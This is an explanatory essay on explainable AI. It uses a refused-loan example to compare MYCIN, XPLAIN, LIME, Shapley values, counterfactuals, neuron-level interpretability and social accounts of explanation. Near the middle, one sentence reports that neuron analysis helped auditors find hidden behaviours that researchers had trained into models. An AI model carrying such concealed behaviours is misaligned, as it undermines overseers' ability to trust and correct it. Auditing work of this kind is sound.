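# What it means to explain an AI system's behaviour: technical output or social practice

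## What people ask for when they ask for an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. It deals mostly with systems whose outputs matter to somebody, such as credit decisions, diagnoses and forecasts of who will find work. Researchers disagree about what an explanation is. Some treat it as an output that a program can compute and a researcher can check against the system. Others treat explaining as something people do together, so that a chart or a paragraph counts as an explanation only if it helps someone to understand. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, leans towards the second view. It holds that whether a text or diagram is an explanation depends on its effect on particular people, and is not a property of the text or diagram itself. Researchers disagree partly because someone who asks "why"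 may want several things at once.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, meaning to fail to repay. The model takes in only two facts: whether the applicant has a low income, and whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past. Its estimates are these:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income not low | 10% | 30% |
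| Low income | 20% | 60% |

The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 40%. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets an estimate of 60%, is refused, and asks why.

The lender could reply by reporting the computation. The model estimated the risk at 60%, the limit is 40%, and income and payment history were the only inputs. In a fuller report, the lender would add that low income alone raises the risk by 10 points and a missed payment alone by 20, while the two together raise it by 50. There is no obvious way to divide that rise between the two facts, so methods that assign each one a score have to rely on a convention.

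The applicant may care more about what to do next. A higher income would lower the estimate to 30%, and not having missed the payment would lower it to 20%, so either change would have been enough. But nobody can undo a missed payment, so only income can still change. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes the same point about a model that counts age against applicants: they cannot become younger, but they might be able to cancel their credit cards. Because knowing the cause of a refusal is different from knowing the remedy, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates what language models write about denied requests, uses one instruction to ask why the request was denied and another to ask exactly what would need to change.

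Or the applicant may be objecting to the rule, and asking why the limit is 40% and not 65%, or why one missed payment should count for so much. The four figures don't answer either question, and the limit isn't part of the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish an AI model, which makes predictions, from the AI system around it, which includes the business rules that turn predictions into actions. A perfect account of the lender's model would explain the 60% prediction but not the refusal. They also separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The second question is about the applicant's finances and the causes of default, and a model can predict default well from facts that correlate with it but don't cause it.

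*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds questions the applicant might reasonably ask: who approved this decision, and who supervises it? Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others.

There is some evidence that people ask for more than the computation. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited at a job agency and in a housing complex where mostly retirees lived. Each participant considered either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for the care of older people, asked a researcher questions about it, and decided whether anyone should adopt it. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know about the intentions behind the system's use, which no trace of a computation contains. Those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. None of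 them had just received a refusal, so the interviews don't show what the loan applicant would ask first.

### The terms

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what someone offers to explain it the explanans. The applicant's "why" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the explanandum, which could be the estimate of 60%, the refusal, or the limit of 40%. The explainer is the person or system that gives the explanation, and the explainee is the person it is meant for. The applicant is both the explainee and the decision subject, a person about whom an AI system makes or supports a decision. The explainee could also be someone else, such as an auditor or one of the lender's engineers.

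*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. The lender's model is highly interpretable because all of it fits in a small table, but most current systems are not. Older programs followed rules that people wrote, whereas a machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings come from fitting it to past examples. A neural network is a machine-learning model that passes numbers through many layers of simple units, each combining the results of the units before it. A language model today is usually a very large neural network that has learned from text to predict what comes next, which allows it to write. Large networks can have billions of settings, and no single one need correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason, so someone could print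 every multiplication behind an answer and still not understand why the network gave it.

Developers therefore often turn to a post hoc explanation, an account of an output produced after the fact, usually with a method separate from the model, so the explanation may not match how the model reached the output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. If the lender's letter cited unstable employment, which the model doesn't use, the letter would be unfaithful however sensible it sounded. Faithfulness also matters legally. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that American creditors who turn down a consumer must send a notice listing the "principal reasons", and that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Faithfulness is hard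 to measure because existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

A justification is an account of why a decision is right or acceptable, whether or not it describes how anyone made the decision. "We refused you because you are a woman" might faithfully explain an indefensible refusal, while a good argument for refusing a risky loan might have played no part in the actual refusal. Philosophers draw a related distinction between the reason someone acted on and the reasons that count in favour of acting. It also matters what is being justified. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition on which a justification answers the question "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" An answer to that question would defend the lender's 60% but not the limit, because an accurate estimate can still be used in an unfair rule.

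### MYCIN and the replayed rule

The lender's table suggests that some of these questions would remain even if anyone could read the system. Researchers ran into the same difficulty decades ago with programs made of readable rules.

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing drugs for them. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism has a certain stain, shape and oxygen requirement, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. MYCIN worked backwards from rules that could identify an organism to rules that could establish their conditions, and it prompted the physician for any missing facts.

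Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning. As it ran, the program built a tree of goals and stored under each goal the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. A physician who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule behind the question in English, separating the conditions it had already established from those still open. Typing WHY again moved one step up the tree, to the goal that rule served, and typing HOW moved down. A physician who typed HOW about the organism's oxygen requirement got the number of the rule that had concluded it, and one who typed HOW about the stain got "You said so" and the number of the earlier question. Translating the rules into English took little work, because they all drew on the same library of 60 building blocks and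 each block had a template for its translation.

The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the team realised that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the question being asked. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added HOW. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

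These answers are hard to fault for faithfulness, since the program used the same rule it displayed. William Clancey discovered what they lacked while building GUIDON, a program to tutor medical students from MYCIN's rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but could not justify it, because the program did not include the facts that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and that people do not want black teeth.

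In other rules, the order of the conditions reflected reasoning that MYCIN had no record of. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because its writer assumed that children are not alcoholics. Sometimes no such reasoning lay behind the order, and the true answer to "Why did this question come before that one?" could be that MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order.

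Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy (the plan for deciding which possibilities to pursue first), structure (the classifications that such a plan relies on, such as common and unusual causes of a disease) and support (the facts that justify a rule). He doubted that the specialists had gone through the supporting steps and the programmers had then left them out, because physicians often could not justify rules that they believed and followed, or gave tentative reasons only after a long delay. If he was right, even a complete record of an expert's thinking would not have contained the justification.

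### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

Clancey used "explain" and "justify" almost as synonyms, but Swartout (1983) distinguished them in *XPLAIN*. He had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in only slightly larger amounts. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and some asked why its advice was sensible ("Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?"). Others did not understand the program's questions. One did not know whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable". The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyse them, but the existing program had no means of answering the requests for justification. Its explanations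 were translations of its own code into English. When a user typed "why?" after being asked for a calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

Swartout compares this to baking from a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for, though whoever devised the recipe did know. Similarly, programmers use the knowledge that would justify a program when they write it, but don't need to put that knowledge into the code. Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the advisory program and keep a record as it did so.

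This program writer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller and smaller goals until it reaches operations a computer can carry out. It draws on two separate bodies of knowledge, the domain model and the domain principles. The domain model contains facts. For example, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, and together they can cause a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles contain methods, such as checking for a finding that adds to a drug's dangerous effect and lowering the dose if it is present. The program writer matches this principle against the facts, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and writes a check for each. It saves the matches and the tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

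When the new program asked for a potassium level and the user typed "why?", it gave the medical argument linking potassium to heart rhythm and heart rhythm to the lower dose. When it next asked for a calcium level and the user typed "why?" again, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the analogy with potassium. Swartout makes his case by comparing such samples with the old program's clearly different output.

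A mistake found during the rebuilding is the better evidence for the distinction. The old program treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it multiplied the dose by 0.67. Its trace recorded this step accurately, although the rule was unjustified. The new program writer accepted a condition only if its effect added to that of the drug in the causal model, and myxedema did not qualify. Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation.

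XPLAIN's justifications went only as deep as the facts and principles people had entered. For instance, it could not explain its test for added effects, although Swartout conceded that a physician might well want to know about it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that justification can also turn into persuasion. XPLAIN was partly protected from this because its arguments came from the record of how the program was built, a constraint that does not apply to a lender who writes a justification after refusing a loan.

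It is also unclear what the equivalent record would be for a model that learns from data. If the lender's model learned from past loans, nobody decided that a missed payment should add 20 points to the risk. But people did decide which facts to use and where to put the limit, and they could have written down why. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that no one can contest a rule that was never recorded. Recent work on medical AI has returned to a distinction close to Swartout's. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that recommends a change of dose and reports scores for age, blood pressure and kidney function. They argue that this answers "How did the algorithm decide?", but the practitioner needs to know "Why does this make sense?"

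Clancey came to think that he had framed the problem too narrowly. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he describes the justification of a rule as a design rationale, an account of what was wrong with the previous version given how people had used it. He no longer regards it as objective proof that the rule is correct. He adds that he had not considered explanation as a negotiation or a joint construction between the parties, because he had thought of the program as an all-knowing expert. MYCIN gave WHY a single fixed meaning. When its developers reviewed its poor answers, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and had already discussed with the program.

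## Explanations computed from the model

MYCIN could display the rule behind a question because people had written that rule. A model that learns from data usually has no such rule to display, so researchers have devised ways to compute an explanation from the model. Much of this work is based on the view that an explanation is either correct or incorrect, just as "the estimate was 60%" is either a correct or an incorrect report of the lender's model. On this view, the correct explanation is the same for the applicant, an auditor and an engineer, though some may find it more useful than others.

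Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, call this assumption realist because it takes explanations to exist outside anyone's mind. Their plainest example is the gradient, which measures how quickly a model's output changes as each input changes slightly. Calculus determines the gradient from the model and the case, regardless of anyone's opinion. Other researchers consider the audience as well as correctness. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that also measurably helps a representative of some target group to understand.

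In the loan case, $z_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 if not, and $z_2$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not. The lender's model $f(z_1, z_2)$ gives, in per cent, $f(0,0)=10$, $f(1,0)=20$, $f(0,1)=30$ and $f(1,1)=60$. The refused applicant has a low income and a missed payment, so their case is $(1,1)$.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is a method of feature attribution, meaning that it gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. It needs only the model's outputs and no view of its inner workings. The idea is that a complicated function may be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case, even if no line fits it overall. A program makes altered copies of the case by removing some of its features, such as words from a text or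 patches from an image. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. The explanation is the simple model $g$ with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The squared difference measures how badly $g$ reproduces the real model on an altered copy $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original case $x$. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity and can rule out any $g$ that uses more than a set number of words.

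For the loan, let $g(z)=\phi_0+\phi_1 z_1+\phi_2 z_2$, so that $\phi_1$ is the score for low income and $\phi_2$ the score for the missed payment. Suppose the program fits $g$ only to the applicant and to the two cases that differ from the applicant in one fact. Three cases are just enough to settle three unknowns:

$$\phi_0+\phi_1+\phi_2=60,\qquad \phi_0+\phi_2=30,\qquad \phi_0+\phi_1=20$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 30 for low income, and subtracting the third from the first gives 40 for the missed payment. That leaves $\phi_0=-10$. The scores exactly match the change in the model's prediction when one of the applicant's facts changes, but they imply an impossible default risk of -10% for someone with neither problem. The model predicts 10% for that person.

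Adding that fourth case to the fit changes the scores. If all four cases count equally, low income gets 20 and the missed payment gets 30, and $g$ gives the applicant a risk of 55%, which is 5 points too low. LIME's weights depend on the width chosen for the neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood narrows, the scores move from 20 and 30 towards 30 and 40. Nothing in the lender's model determines which width is right.

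Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear near a case that no linear explanation is faithful, and they suggest estimating the fit and reporting it to the user. They also tested LIME on models that they had restricted to at most ten features per case, so that they knew which features mattered. Such a test requires a right answer, which here was that set of features. LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

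### SHAP: sharing out the rise

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a score for each feature. They set three conditions for the scores. The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, that feature's score must not fall.

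Only one set of scores meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which come from the branch of game theory that studies how partners should divide what they have earned together. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$. The square bracket is the change in the output when $i$ is added to that group. The fraction in front weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order of adding the features one by one.

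With two features there are only two orders. Starting from an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 10%, the calculation runs as follows:

| Order | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 40 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Payment first | 30 (from 30% to 60%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The averages add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. But using them to predict other cases gives a risk of 30% for low income alone and 40% for a missed payment alone, both 10 points too high. No pair of scores can fit all four cases, because low income adds 10 points for someone who has never missed a payment and 30 points for someone who has.

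Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's procedure yields the Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. With those weights, the line must match the model exactly in the full case and the empty one. In the loan example, the line must pass through 60% and 10%, and the error falls on the two cases in between.

The scores are unique only once a comparison has been chosen. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction, whereas the table above starts from an applicant with neither problem. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, the average prediction would be 30%, and the Shapley values would be 12.5 for low income and 17.5 for the missed payment. Those scores add up to the 30 points by which the applicant's estimate exceeds the average. The arithmetic is equally exact, but the question has changed from why the estimate is 60% rather than 10% to why it is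 60% rather than 30%.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered case $x'$ that is as close as possible to the real case $x$ but produces the desired output $y'$:

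$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second, $d$, is the distance between the real case and the altered one. The program keeps raising $\lambda$, which makes the penalty heavier, until it finds an altered case whose output is close enough to the desired one.

In the loan case, any estimate of 40% or less is low enough, and the natural way to measure distance is to count the facts that change. Either a higher income or a clean payment record would have been enough on its own, so there are two closest counterfactuals. Both are true, and they don't provide a ranking of the two facts.

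With features such as grades and exam scores, the result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year results at law school from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the program raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, because grades run on a much smaller scale than exam scores and so a large change in them added little to the distance. When the researchers kept the same network but scaled each feature by how much it varies among students, the program left that student's grades alone and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

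For both black students in the sample, the program also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, being told that a higher income would have been enough does not show that the missed payment had no effect.

The proposal by Wachter and colleagues only partly fits the view of explanation as a correct output. The model determines whether a counterfactual is true. But they wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one. They therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change, and the model has no information about that.

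### Why the answers differ

The lender can now give the applicant three different accounts, all accurate.

| Method | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to the nearest cases | Low income 30, missed payment 40 | How far would the estimate fall if only this fact changed? |
| Shapley values | Low income 20, missed payment 30 | How much of the rise from 10% to 60% belongs to each fact? |
| Counterfactual | Either change is enough | What is the least that would have reversed the refusal? |

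The scores differ because the two facts together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. Removing either fact removes all of that extra 20, so the linear fit counts it twice, and its scores add up to 70. The Shapley values split it equally between the two facts. Either treatment is reasonable, but an applicant could not interpret a letter that reported "missed payment: 40" without naming the method.

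Mattioli and colleagues observe that explanations of a model's decision are almost never unique. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026), who also uses the example of a refused loan, attributes some of this variety to techniques drawing on different evidence and answering different questions. This is compatible with the view that explanations have correct answers, because an ambiguous question can have several. But the lender can't calculate from the model which question the applicant meant.

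### Causes inside the network

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, so they can't show how a model computes its outputs. Two small networks could both reproduce the lender's four estimates in different ways. The first adds 10 points for low income and 20 for a missed payment, and has a separate unit that adds 20 more when both are present. The second has one unit for each combination, and the unit for applicants with both problems adds all 50 points. Because the networks always agree, every explanation in the table above would be identical for both. If an engineer switched off the unit that responds to both problems, the first network's estimate for the applicant would fall to 40% and the second's to 10%.

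Mechanistic interpretability is the study of such internal causes. Researchers form a hypothesis about what some part of a network does, then switch that part off or alter it and check whether the output changes as predicted. They first have to decide what counts as a part. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a simple unit that passes on a number called its activation, but researchers found that some neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to describe the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few features that are easier to recognise.

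Two publications challenged that conclusion in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's activity can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. In October, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. On that count, roughly 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons appear to mix unrelated jobs because their original job grew during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then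 "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it and on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more rigorously by using descriptions of neurons to make predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does in a related model. Given only the description, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text apart from passages that would make the neuron fire. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated jobs.

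*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in November, supports the revival of the neuron with a different measure. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. That does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could add only one concept at a time and still add different ones on different occasions.

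Knowing what each part does is also not enough to explain an output. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needs at each step (roughly one word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read an explanation covering that many neurons for every word of an answer. The contrast with the 100 neurons in the grammar task suggests that mechanistic explanations will be manageable for one narrow pattern of behaviour, but much less so for everything that went into a particular reply.

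Auditors may get more from this research than people affected by a model's decisions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

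### Why a convincing account is not enough

The best argument for putting the model first is that the true explanation is sometimes one that nobody would have found convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. When they ran LIME on one prediction, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On pages from religious and atheist websites, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. An explanation that cited words such as "God" or "church" would have convinced more readers and hidden the fault.

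Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the two qualities that differ in this example, faithfulness and plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people). They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no cause to doubt it.

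Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not ask people to rate faithfulness. People who don't know how the model works can only report whether an explanation sounds right, and anyone who did know wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights correctly showed what had influenced the model. The example is artificial, but it shows that an explanation can be useful without being true of the model.

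A check on faithfulness therefore has to involve the model, and the explanation has to be able to fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition for current interpretability tools, because a check that could not refute an explanation would let almost anything count as an explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that some methods yield plausible accounts even of networks with random settings.

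It is less clear what would count as a complete match. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some existing tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The two imaginary loan networks are a counterexample. They also note that an explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. This is sensible, but it weakens the idea that an explanation's correctness depends only on the model, because someone has to decide how much faithfulness is enough. A judge should presumably demand more than a person choosing a film.

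The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2018, arguing that if a post hoc explanation always departs from the model somewhere, developers can avoid the problem by building models that people can read directly. Lundberg and Lee also concede that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In the loan case, the lender could hand over the table of four estimates, which would be exact for every applicant and make LIME and SHAP unnecessary. Such a model would also avoid the charge that post hoc accounts merely rationalise decisions, though critics object that even a complete account may not meet its recipient's needs.

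Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that lets a network give different weights to different words in a text. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in record of which words mattered, until later studies cast doubt on this. The objection has little force against a table of four numbers, but more against large models that people call interpretable because one of their components is easy to display.

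### Correct for which purpose

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure also depends on age, a good model will use the patient's age to work out how unusual the reading is. Age therefore gets a substantial score, although a doctor can't learn anything from age alone about whether the patient has the disease. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues collect results showing that LIME, common forms of Shapley values and counterfactual methods all assign importance to such variables, as do the weights of the simplest linear models.

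In their simplest example, the model receives two inputs, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$, where $Y$ is the quantity to predict and $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$. Adding the two inputs gives $Y$ exactly, so the best model gives both the same weight. Editing only the entry for $X_2$ in the data changes the prediction, but if $X_2$ changes in the world, $X_1$ changes by the opposite amount and the prediction stays the same. The question "does the model depend on $X_2$?" therefore has two defensible answers, and choosing between them requires information about how the inputs are related, which the model's formula does not contain.

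Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to methods developed without a formal statement of what they should find. LIME's inventors, they note, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so a feature counts as important simply because LIME highlights it. They want researchers to begin with a purpose, such as finding faults in a model or choosing a treatment, and to state mathematically what a correct explanation for that purpose would be. Researchers could then test their methods on artificial data for which they know the correct explanation. For several purposes, Haufe and colleagues propose as a minimum condition that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the variable the model predicts.

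The condition suits a doctor who wants to learn about the disease, but is less suited to the lender's letter. The applicant is entitled to know what the lender's model used, so a faithful account would have to mention even an input that served only to adjust another. The applicant might also want advice on how to avoid defaulting, and here Haufe and colleagues' warning applies in full: a change that lowers the model's estimate need not lower the real risk.

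## The argument that explaining is a social practice

The lender's model can't determine which question the applicant has in mind, but a loan officer would normally ask. Researchers who regard explaining as a social practice build on this, arguing that people decide together what needs explaining and how much explanation is enough. On their view, a list of scores is at most material for an explanation.

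### How people explain things to each other

Miller did much of the groundwork by surveying more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He thought AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help others.

His first finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. Miller calls the thing that didn't happen the foil. Suppose the loan applicant has a sister with an equally low income who has never missed a payment, and a neighbour who has missed a payment but earns more. The lender approved both, because their estimates were 20% and 30%. If the applicant means "Why did you refuse me and not my sister?", the answer is the missed payment, but if the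 comparison is with the neighbour, the answer is the low income. A search for the smallest change finds both answers, but which one the applicant needs depends on the foil, which only the applicant knows.

People also explain events selectively, picking one or two causes out of a very large number. The causes of a bouncing ball coming to rest run back to the Big Bang, but most adults can explain to a child why it stops. Miller reports that cognitive biases influence which causes people pick. He also found that probabilities make poor explanations. Telling the applicant that 60% of similar borrowers default would probably not satisfy them unless the lender could also say why such borrowers default. Miller argues that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for the person who asked, though he doesn't deny that probabilities matter to whether an explanation is true.

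Finally, explanations are social. People give them in conversation or other interactions, and fit them to what they think the other person believes. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why the system labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the system answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The user then asks how it arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training examples. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the system replies that it only classifies arthropods.

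Each answer in this exchange is short, and none would have been enough by itself. By the last question, the user has moved from asking about the picture to asking what the system is for. To take part in such a conversation, a program would have to track what it had told the user and estimate what the user had concluded from it.

Most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to each other. He extends it to machines partly because other researchers have argued that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. This prediction is reasonable, but only experiments with users can show how far it holds.

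### Three assumptions in explainable AI

Miller described the social side of explaining as a transfer of knowledge from one person to another. In 2021, twenty linguists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists, most of them at the German universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, argued that this still gave the explainee too small a role. They criticised three assumptions that they found throughout XAI.

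One assumption is that the explainee is passive. Researchers often call an explanation complete if it accurately describes how a system works inside. They then assume that making this information available will produce understanding, and that understanding will enable the person to act. On this view, explainees are interchangeable. The lender's table of four estimates would count as complete even if the applicant couldn't read a table.

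Other researchers try to personalise explanations using a profile of the user, which may include the person's role, expertise, motivation and available time. The Paderborn group objects that this reduces social interaction to a choice among ready-made explanations. Two applicants with identical profiles might understand the first sentence of an explanation differently and need different second sentences. A profile made before the conversation can't reflect that, so a system would also have to follow each person's understanding as it changes.

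The remaining assumption is that the explanandum is fixed in advance. This suits a scientist who wants to explain a particular phenomenon. But in everyday life, people often discover what they don't understand while someone is explaining something else, and clearing up one point can reveal another that confuses them. The group therefore calls the explanandum a "moving target".

This view can be combined with the demand by Haufe and colleagues that researchers state the purpose of an explanation mathematically before they choose a method, although the two seem to conflict. Researchers can define in advance what a correct answer to each of several questions would be, then find out in conversation which question the person is asking. The Paderborn group rules out choosing the question on the person's behalf and calling the answer complete.

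### Building an understanding together

The group's alternative begins with co-construction, in which the explainer and explainee together decide what to explain and build an understanding of it. The explainee contributes by asking questions, objecting, looking puzzled or saying they have heard enough. Staying silent also contributes, but the explainer can easily misread it.

For this to work, the partners have to monitor each other for signs of understanding or confusion. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs of people who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors in a joint task as pairs who could. However, the task was not explaining, and the Paderborn group acknowledges that researchers still have to check whether the result carries over to explaining.

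An explainer who notices confusion can respond with scaffolding, which is temporary support fitted to what the other person can almost do alone. The idea comes from research on how adults help children. Parents demonstrating an action, for example, make larger movements when they see the child's attention drifting, and a good tutor gives less help as the learner improves. In *Adaptation*, a chapter on how systems could adjust to individual users, Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring and scaffolding as mutual support between explainer and explainee, and note that the evidence for both is best established in tutoring. Explainees help explainers too, as when a loan applicant shows the loan officer where to begin by saying "I know about the missed payment, but I don't see why my income matters."

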